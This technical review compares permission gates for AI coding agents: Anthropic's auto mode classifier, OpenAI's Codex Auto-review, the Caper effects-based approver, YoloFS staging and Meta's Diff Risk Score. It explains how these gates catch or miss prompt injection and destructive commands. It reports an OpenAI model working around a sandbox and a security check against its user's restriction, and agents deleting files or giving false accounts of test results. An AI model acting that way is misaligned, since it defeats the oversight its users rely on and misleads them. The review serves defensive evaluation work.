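Another difficulty is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, 6 of them with serious harm. If the safety system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in each group or how often each mode was flagged. The figures are consistent with the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but they do not prove it.

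### Current defaults and high-stakes work

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plans, with Enterprise and API access to follow, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since August, Anthropic has made it the default more widely. The table shows which mode a terminal or VS Code session starts in by default, based on Anthropic's September documentation and the current version. It lists scripted runs, which have no user to answer a prompt, separately.

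| Session | August default, before version 2.1.283 | Version 2.1.283 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Auto | Auto |
| Enterprise plans and API accounts | Manual | Auto |
| Cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock | Manual | Auto |
| Scripted runs | Manual | Manual |

Some scripted runs could still start in auto mode until version 2.1.302. In Manual mode, a scripted run refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or a program supplied by the user approves it. Sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, also start in Manual mode. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that limits and plan entitlements change weekly, so a company should check which version its developers have installed.

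Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally still applies now that auto mode is the default. Its documentation recommends auto mode for tasks where the user trusts the general direction. The default rules block production deployments and database migrations that the user has not explicitly requested. But a user working on a deployment has probably mentioned deploying several times, and the classifier has mistaken that sort of evidence for consent.

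One engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when a session touches production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic's testers stopped few dangerous commands, so this works only if he keeps reading the calls. An ask rule for the deployment command is less tiring. It forces a prompt for every matching command, even in auto mode, while the classifier still reviews the rest.

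## A risk-based gate at the sandbox boundary: Codex Auto-review

Auto mode's classifier reviews most shell commands, including many that can only affect the project. OpenAI's Auto-review, released for Codex in April 2026, has far less to review because anything the sandbox permits runs without review. When Codex asks to go beyond the sandbox's limits, the request goes to a second model, the reviewer, instead of a person.

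OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on does not give the agent access to any more folders or network connections. The approval policy still determines which actions need approval, and when it is set to *never*, there is nothing to review. *Harness Engineering* (2026), an independent study of the source code of eleven coding agents, lists the reviewer as the third of four permission layers in the July version of Codex, after command rules and hooks.

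Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer is separate because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately.

### What reaches the reviewer and what it sees

The reviewer handles requests to:

- run a shell command outside the sandbox;
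- reach a network address that the sandbox or policy blocks;
- edit a file outside the writable roots;
- use an MCP tool or app that needs approval;
- open a new website in Codex's browser.

In the invoicing example, the edit to the project would run without review, while the package download and the copy to the team folder would go to the reviewer. Codex still needs the user's approval to operate a desktop application directly.

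The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's messages to the user, and relevant tool calls and their output. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps in the context, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

Codex's reviewer receives the agent's prose and the tool output, while the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode receives neither. The reviewer can therefore check more facts, but planted text can reach it, and the agent's account of its own action may sway its decision. Anthropic's classifier did worse when given this extra material, but OpenAI uses a different model and policy, so that result may not apply to Codex.

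The default policy targets four kinds of action: sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and taking destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. In its account of how its staff use Codex, OpenAI says the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. The reviewer can therefore misjudge consent, as auto mode's classifier did. A company can adapt the policy to its own systems, and the company's version takes precedence over a user's.

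### What happens after a denial

When the reviewer denies a request, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result through a workaround. The agent must then either take a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.

Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews. False denials alone are unlikely to trigger the second limit, but they can add up to reach auto mode's limit, which covers a whole session. If the reviewer wrongly denied 0.9% of harmless requests, it would make about one false denial per 100 reviews. Ten denials in 50 reviews suggest that the agent keeps requesting something it should not have, or that the policy does not suit the work.

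The limits also give a dangerous request fewer chances to get through. Suppose the reviewer has a 90% chance of denying each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it approves at least one of *k* attempts is then 1 − 0.9ᵏ, or 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten. These figures are probably too high for identical requests, because a reviewer that has denied a request once is likely to deny it again.

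A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action that was denied. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that type of denial. At an ordinary permission prompt, one careless click is enough to let the action run.

Some teams may instead want certain commands always to go to a person. The documentation released in November covers command rules that require fresh human approval, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements.

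### The 10,000-action snapshot

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on interruptions with a snapshot of internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which denied them; Codex found a safer route | 4 |
| Went to the reviewer, which denied them; Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |
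| Total | 10,000 |

Only 3 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted someone, 240 times fewer than with manual approval. OpenAI puts the general reduction at roughly 200 times. By the end of April, most of the tokens its staff used in the Codex desktop app came from Auto-review sessions.

The ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

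The snapshot counts decisions but doesn't show how many were right, so it can't be used to work out how many dangerous requests went ahead. If all 7 denials were correct and the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests, there were about 8 of them and 1 went ahead. If it instead catches only 19%, as auto mode did on deliberately vague tasks, there were about 37 and 30 went ahead.

### The April 2026 evaluation

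OpenAI tested the reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, on real requests. OpenAI also used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains few dangerous actions.

| Test | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | Requests approved | 99.1% |
| All actions, including those in the sandbox | Actions that went ahead | 99.93% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Actions denied | 90.3% |
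| Synthetic prompt injections, main categories | Actions denied | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard) | Runs with at least one action denied | 96.1% |

The 99.1% says little about whether the reviewer was right. OpenAI took the requests from internal sessions in March 2026 and compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. The figure therefore measures agreement with people who may have clicked "approve" without reading. Suppose users approved 10,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. Three very different reviewers could score as follows:

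| Reviewer | Dangerous requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches every danger | 20 | 70 | 99.1% |
| Misses every danger | 0 | 90 | 99.1% |

The reviewer that does nothing gets the best score, and the other two tie. The figure still limits how high the false-positive rate could have been. If nearly all the requests were harmless, the reviewer wrongly flagged at most about 0.9% of them. Trębacz and colleagues reasonably present the figure as a measure of usability. The 99.93% is higher only because it also counts unreviewed actions.

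The overeagerness tests covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The reviewer caught 90.3% of these dangerous actions, so it approved about one in ten. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) misreads this figure as meaning that the reviewer flags one in ten legitimate security operations. The figure also doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode, whose 83% was measured on real overeager actions.

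The 99.3% for prompt injection covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI counted all its attack categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed, so the test's labels may have been too strict. Still, the lower figure is a better starting point for a team worried about losing a database, because the higher one excludes deletions.

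MonitoringBench has a looser standard, since one denial anywhere in a run counts as a success. At a false-positive rate of 0.9%, a run with 100 harmless requests would have about a 60% chance of at least one denial. A denial counts even if it comes after the damage. To interpret the 96.1%, readers would need to know how often the reviewer denies something in harmless runs of the same length.

OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The company was working on fixes but does not expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

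The reviewer has probably changed since April. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The notice does not identify the model Auto-review uses now. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and judging what the user wanted. The current reviewer may therefore be more accurate, but the April figures do not measure its performance.

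### The Trajectory Labs comparison

The Trajectory Labs evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026, also tested Auto-review. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded, compared with none of 720 against Claude Code's auto mode.

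| Product and model | Success rate without the gate | Success rate with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Most of the gap between the products therefore existed before either gate acted. Codex's protections reduced successful attacks by about 69%. But the Codex figure without the gate comes from Full Access mode, which also removes the sandbox, so the sandbox, the reviewer or both may have caused the reduction.

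Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own MCP tools, and Auto-review examines an MCP call only if the tool's labels or settings require approval. Anthropic does not say how the tools were labelled, so it is unclear whether the reviewer misjudged all 42 successful attacks or never received some of them. Trajectory Labs did not test the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, and Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

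Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand, and the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model that is not in the results. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at "high". Zero successes in 720 attempts is a less precise result than it appears, because each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times and runs of the same scenario are closely related. The result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, or up to about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are.

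The comparison is also out of date. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement and that the new version could change the results. Vaughan dates a release with "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models" to 5 August.

### Harm inside the sandbox and across several steps

Auto-review does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox, so the agent can overwrite a user's unsaved work or write faulty code into the project without triggering a review. Version control and a merge gate can catch some of this later.

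The sandbox still limits how far a mistake can reach. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, discussed reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. He said this happened most often in Full Access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review, when the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). The usual preset would have required approval to delete files outside the project. Sottiaux gave no counts, so readers cannot tell from his statement how much safer the other modes are.

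Auto-review is not meant to guard against a model that hides its intent, and such a model could also do damage inside the sandbox. For such models, Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning, which the reviewer does not receive.

But a gate can also miss harm when the agent hides nothing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user told it to post its results only to Slack. It spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox, then also published the results on GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions.

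In another case, a security check blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model then took a series of steps designed to avoid the check, and described this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the result. A gate that checked only whether the next action was allowed could miss the evidence in those comments and reasoning.

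Auto-review's compact transcript includes some of this history, but Auto-review uses it only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, and a summary of a run that lasts days may omit the step that matters. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because it would also stop many harmless actions that look just like the individual steps.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, because models had tended to lose track of them.

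To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity, but it gives no numbers. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, which makes the improvement harder to measure. The severity ratings may also understate the risk, because one of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

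OpenAI restored limited access and says it saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It deliberately made the first safeguards conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. It has not published a false-positive rate. Outside researchers have begun to build tests for this kind of monitoring. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted ATBench, a benchmark that judges the safety of whole sequences of actions, to Codex. The benchmark classifies cases by the source of the risk, the way the agent fails and the harm that results.

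A monitor may detect a harmful sequence of actions only after several of them have taken effect, so an irreversible action still needs a gate before it runs.

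## Judging a command by its effects: the Caper experiment

Auto-review does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and auto mode's classifier often receives a command without the script or build file that the command runs. Either gate can therefore let a familiar command destroy files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove a project's build files and recompile it, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program Make follows recipes in a project file called the Makefile. In one project, the `clean` recipe deletes only the `build` folder, which the next step recreates, but in another it deletes the source code and the version history. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

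An approver can't judge a command by its effects alone either, because a user may want a folder of source code deleted. The approver has to know what the command does in this project and whether that falls within the task. Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper that checks this by first running the command in an environment where it can undo the result.

### How Caper works

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Each time the agent proposes a shell command, Caper goes through five steps:

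1. *Snapshot.* Caper saves the state of the container's files.
2. *Run.* It runs the command with the network switched off and records what the command's processes ask the operating system to do. The agent does not receive the output yet.
3. *Report.* It reduces this record to a short list of effects: file changes, reads of passwords and other secrets, attempts to connect to other machines, and output.
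4. *Decision.* A model approver receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
5. *Keep or restore.* If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try a safer way.

The third step matters because the raw record is mostly noise, such as programs loading their own libraries. In one test, an agent ran a project's script for checking dependencies. The raw record was 165 KB, and Caper's report was 3.4 KB. The report listed a read of `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and several failed attempts to reach outside addresses. The approver blocked the command because a dependency check needs neither. For small text files, the report also includes the lines that changed.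 It never includes the value of a secret, and it shows how much Caper left out.

An allowed command runs only once, so the files Caper keeps are the ones the approver assessed. If the command were run first as a trial and then again for real, the results could differ.

The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver takes longer, with a median of about 3.2 seconds. Model fees were about $0.019 per task, compared with $0.006 for the agent without a gate.

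### Two sets of dangerous tasks

The first set comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 716 tasks in small software projects. SABER scores what the agent did to the project, whereas many older tests score whether a model refuses a harmful request. Some of the tasks contain planted instructions. In others, the agent can do something reasonable in a safe or a risky way, or the project's files contain a warning that makes the request unsafe. For instance, resetting a database can be routine in development but catastrophic in production. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

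They built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 projects that Zhong and colleagues had used to test their file system. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, except for the tool's code, so blocking the twin's command is a false alarm.

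The same agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, worked behind every gate. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Gate | Basis for the decision | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE | Written rules; a model for unclear cases | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
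| TS-Guard | Model reads request, history and action | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Model reads request and command | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | Model reads request and command | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Auto mode, substitute model | Rules, then a model reads the transcript | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | Agent reviews its own file changes | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
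| Caper inside Claude Code | Model reads observed effects | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper | Model reads observed effects | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

CARE is the only mainly rule-based gate in the comparison. It checks a command's syntax, the paths it touches and where its parts came from. On SABER it did about as well as auto mode, and its model fees rounded to zero. On YoloFS-Ext it was hardly better than no gate, because the danger was not in the text its rules check. The models that read the same text did little better there, so replacing the rules with a model's judgment didn't solve the problem.

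More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no gate. On YoloFS-Ext, it blocked 39% of all commands but stopped the harmful command in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. It may have blocked commands the agent would have used to inspect the tool before running it.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode by running the official Claude Code software with its own rules and classifier instructions, but they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's product. Caper's approver was also GPT-5.6 Luna, which makes the comparison a fairer test of method. When they replaced the classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, 10.0% of the SABER tasks ended in harm, down from 14.8%. The drop on YoloFS-Ext was much larger, from 62.7% to 6.9%.

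### How far to trust the scores

Every system ran each task only once, but the main gaps are too wide to be chance. On SABER, the 95% interval is 5.0% to 9.1% for Caper and 12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode. Caper's two versions differ by a single task on YoloFS-Ext, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

Wu and colleagues designed Caper, the winning gate, built one of the benchmarks and changed the scoring of the other, SABER. They had found that SABER's scoring counted some harmless commands as harmful, such as one that only checked a script for errors. With the original scoring, harm was 9.0% for Caper and between 16.0% and 23.4% for the six existing systems, so the ranking does not depend on the change.

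The SABER rates also exclude tasks that did not get a final verdict in every system. The published percentages fit a total of 580 tasks, not the full 682. The excluded tasks were not a random sample, since only 47 of the 84 tasks about destroying files seem to have remained.

Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, which is an unusually clean measure of false alarms, but it applies to tasks in which the agent runs one tool with one clear purpose. On SABER, Caper blocked 24% of all commands and intervened at least once in 79% of the tasks, although the agent caused harm in only about 20% of them without a gate. SABER has no harmless twins, so there is no way to tell how many of those blocks were mistakes. The agent also safely completed fewer tasks, 48.6% with Caper compared with 57.4% without a gate. Safe outcomes stayed level, as Wu and colleagues report, only because they also count a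 task as safe if the agent declines it or stops to ask the user.

The average also combines very different results for different kinds of harm. Code tampering occurred in 2.6% of the relevant tasks with Caper, compared with 17.5% with auto mode. Data destruction, the kind of harm Lemkin suffered on Replit, occurred in 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of one task. Both did better than no gate (27.3%), but on this evidence Caper has no advantage over auto mode in preventing data loss.

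### What observing the effects adds

Caper differs from the other gates in several ways, including its instructions to the approver. To isolate the report's contribution, Wu and colleagues ran tests on YoloFS-Ext that kept the same approver but changed what it received.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
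| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Without evidence of a command's effects, the approver could prevent harm only by treating every command as suspect. More context made it stricter, so it also blocked more harmless commands. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but left the approver unsure about safe tools. The main advantage of observation is therefore that it removes false alarms, which matters because users would soon switch off a gate that blocks three in five harmless commands.

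The last row is surprising because the approver did best when it knew least about the task. One explanation is that the conversation contained reasons to excuse the damage, much as the agent's prose misled auto mode's classifier in Anthropic's own tests. The benchmark also lets an approver succeed without knowing the task. The damaged file is never one that the user mentioned, so an approver that objects to any unexplained deletion will be right. In ordinary work, a user may well ask for a deletion, and an approver that can't see the request couldn't tell whether the deletion was wanted.

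Observing a command's effects doesn't make up for a weak approver. With a less capable model, adding the report cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model approved damaging commands even when the report contained evidence of the damage.

In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver blocked the command because it lost data without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. The approver did not need to understand the database's contents to notice the loss, but a loss that left the file the same size would have been harder to notice.

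### Staged file systems

YoloFS, a file system from Zhong and colleagues, also works from observed effects. It holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent's later commands run as though the change had happened. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the changes for the agent, which can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. The agent cannot commit its own changes to the original files.

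Git, the usual version control system, offers less protection. It tracks only chosen files inside one project, and its history sits in a folder that the agent can delete. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the reports of harm they analysed involved files outside the project.

In the YoloFS developers' own tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. The damage in the other 3 stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and needed the user less.

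Agents caught the damage about as well in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. They reversed a change in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks where they reversed nothing. The 3 and the 33 together make up the 35.3% in the table, which counts damage in the staged files that the agent would hand to the user. Nobody played the user, so the figure measures how much damage a reviewer would have to catch. Wu and colleagues also left out the prompts that YoloFS shows before an agent reads sensitive files.

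For the same reason, the SABER result for YoloFS (21.2%, against 19.7% with no gate) is weak evidence against staging. The difference is small enough to be chance, and YoloFS ran inside Claude Code while the agent without a gate did not. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that nobody can recall a credential once it is sent, which is true but may not be the cause here.

Caper doesn't need a person to be present, but if its approver makes a mistake, the change takes effect immediately. YoloFS lets a person reject the change hours later, but they have to spot one bad deletion in what may be a long list of changed files. Such a list is still easier to judge than the raw commands that many permission prompts display.

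### Agents that judge their own success

YoloFS first relies on the agent to recognise its own damage, which agents often fail to do. Some of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues recorded how the agent reacted. In 68% of these cases, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured the problem in a different setting. An agent repeatedly changed a product to make it work better for simulated users, whose responses it could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement after each of 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the measured result had stayed the same or got worse. A gate that trusted the agent accepted every change, and the product ended 19% below its best state.

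Adding a separate model as a judge did not fix this. The judge read the full text of the product, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the product itself contained the evidence of success, the same judge no longer accepted changes that brought no progress. Park and Choi conclude that an evaluator's access to the relevant facts matters more than the evaluator's quality.

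Park and Choi's work is a preliminary pilot with one agent, and it concerns progress, not safety. But the pattern matches the Caper experiment, in which one model blocked 62% of the harmless twins without the observed effects and 1% with them. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long technical review, Jarmak (2026) draws a practical rule from Park and Choi that a gate must observe the state in which success is defined. If success means customers can still log in, the gate has to check a login, because neither the code nor the agent's summary shows whether they can.

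Newer models still need such checks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents that keep building on their own code. Two Claude models disclosed gaps in 68% and 52% of the steps they failed, and no other model did so in more than 37%. Even the model with the highest rate reported no gap in about a third of its failed steps.

### Effects that leave the container

A risk-based gate that runs a command before judging it must be able to observe the command's effects and reverse them. Caper can do both only for files in its container. A sent email, a payment or a change to a production system takes effect before the approver decides, and restoring the snapshot doesn't undo it.

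Caper avoids this by keeping the network off, so the approver learns that a command tried to connect but not what would have happened next. If the Kiro agent at AWS had worked behind Caper, its command to delete the environment would have failed for lack of a connection, and the report would have listed an attempt to reach an AWS address. A harmless status check could have produced much the same entry, so the approver would still have had to read the command's text to tell the two apart.

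Wu and colleagues suggest routing the traffic to a recording proxy, a program that answers with placeholders and adds each request to the report. The approver could then read a request to delete an environment before it reached AWS. The report still would not show what depended on that environment, and a script that needs a real answer to its first request may never send the dangerous one. Once the approver agrees, the command also has to run again with a real connection, and this second run may differ from the one the approver observed.

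Downloads are easier. Packages from an approved site end up in the container, and Caper can remove them along with everything else.

Some changes outside the container become reversible if someone prepares for them. An operator can copy a database before a migration and restore it afterwards, though orders that customers place in between may be lost. As Jarmak notes, a snapshot controlled by the same account as the original may disappear with it, so no credential available to the agent should be able to delete or alter backups.

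Caper has limits inside the container too. It restores files but cannot undo everything a running process has done. It checks only shell commands, so an edit that is harmful by itself, such as overwriting a settings file, gets no effects report. It also observes only one run, and a tool may behave differently the next time. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to get past it, so the 6.7% and 7.8% rates apply only to accidents and fixed traps, and the rate against such an attacker is unknown.

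## Scoring code changes before release: Meta's Diff Risk Score

Caper runs a command in a container first, so it can judge the command by its effects. This doesn't work for a change to a live service, because a fault may appear only once millions of people use the new code. Meta therefore estimates the risk before release, using a record of past changes and the incidents they caused. The estimate is called the Diff Risk Score because Meta's engineers call a proposed code change a *diff*.

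### What the score predicts

The score estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe fault that affects users. Meta investigates every such fault and records what triggered it. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research on predicting faulty changes has to guess the cause from the later fix, so Meta's labels are unusually reliable.

Meta researchers trained several models on 855,282 changes made in one part of the company between January 2022 and May 2023. Of these, 1,981 (0.23%) had caused an incident. The model in use at the time was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that combined about a dozen facts, such as the size of the change, the author's experience and whether an earlier incident had involved the same file. It did not use the code itself, so it might flag a change that only edited comments if the file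 had been involved in earlier incidents.

The best new model was a language model that read the change's title, the author's test plan and the changed lines. Abreu and colleagues trained it to output 1 for changes that had caused an incident and 0 for the rest. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to an output of 1.

The test used about 181,000 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. A gate that picked changes at random would catch 10% of the harmful ones by stopping 10% of all changes. The models did better:

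| Share of changes gated | Harmful changes caught, logistic regression | Harmful changes caught, language model | Gated changes per harmful one, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (weekends) | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% (medium impact on users) | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% (high impact on users) | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

The last column is calculated from the others. Even among the riskiest 5%, more than 99% of the changes were harmless. So many false alarms are tolerable if the gate only delays a change or sends it for another review, but the score would be a poor basis for rejecting changes outright.

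"Caught" here means the model would have flagged the change. The incident might still have happened, because an author who has to wait over the weekend can release the same faulty code on Monday.

These figures describe a model from 2024 and data from 2023. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives catching 60% of harmful changes by flagging 10% of all changes as an example of what the score aims for, not as a measurement.

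### From blanket freezes to gated changes

Meta used to stop all changes during sensitive periods such as holidays. Engineers objected because the freeze also delayed work on internal tools that no customer would notice. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule-based gate that followed. Experts listed the parts of the code they considered most dangerous, and the freeze applied only to those parts. In a test on past data, this rule would have gated 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of the harmful ones. With the same number of changes gated, a model that scored files would have caught 56% of the harmful changes, and a model that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8%.

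Meta first relied on a risk model for a major event in July 2023. Over three days, the gate stopped 26% of changes, though engineers released about a third of those by giving an accepted reason. No incidents followed, but the test was short. In the winter freeze later that year, the gate stopped 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went out and there were 52% fewer incidents.

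Together, those two figures mean that incidents per released change fell by about two thirds. But the comparison has no control group, and other things, such as testing or the reliability of the underlying systems, may have improved in the same year. It is better evidence that Meta could relax the freeze without obvious harm than that the score prevented half the incidents.

Meta (2025) later reported that the score had ended major code freezes. During one event for business partners in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, with "minimal production impact". The company did not say how many incidents that phrase covers. By then it had 19 uses for its risk tools.

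One of the newer uses, assigning an extra reviewer to high-risk changes, has better evidence behind it. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach, using reviewers with relevant experience, on more than 15,000 of the riskiest 5% of changes. A warning appeared if the author tried to release the change without the extra reviewer's approval, though the author could override it by giving a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The trial shows that a score can direct attention with little extra reviewing time. But it measured success mainly by the score and by reviewers' activity, so it leaves open whether fewer incidents followed.

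### Choosing a threshold

Mockus and colleagues set the threshold according to the share of changes they were willing to gate. They ran the model on three to six months of past changes to see how scores were distributed. To gate 20% of changes, for example, they used the score that only 20% of the past changes exceeded. This keeps the number of interruptions predictable, but it does not show whether each one is worthwhile.

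That depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a change causes harm, *L* the loss if it does, *h* the share of harmful changes that the person would catch, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *h* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*L* × *h*).

Suppose a harmful change would cause a $10,000 loss and asking a reviewer takes $2 of their time. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes, asking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2 / 9,000, or about 0.02%. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the threshold is 2 / 1,360, or about 0.15%, which is nearly seven times as high.

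Raising the threshold does not make the changes below it safer. A hypothetical change with a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss has an expected loss of $10. Blocking it would cost the team $5 in lost benefit, while a $1 backup would reduce the possible loss to $500.

| Choice | Expected loss from harm | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it run | $10.00 | – | $10.00 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 90% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
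| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $8.64 | $2.00 | $10.64 |
| Block it | – | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Make a backup, then let it run | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |

Asking the weak reviewer leads to a greater loss than having no gate, and blocking the change leads to less than half as much. The backup leads to the smallest loss because it limits the damage without relying on anyone to notice the danger. Meta similarly lets authors clear a high-risk warning by adding a safe rollback plan, such as a switch that turns off the new code.

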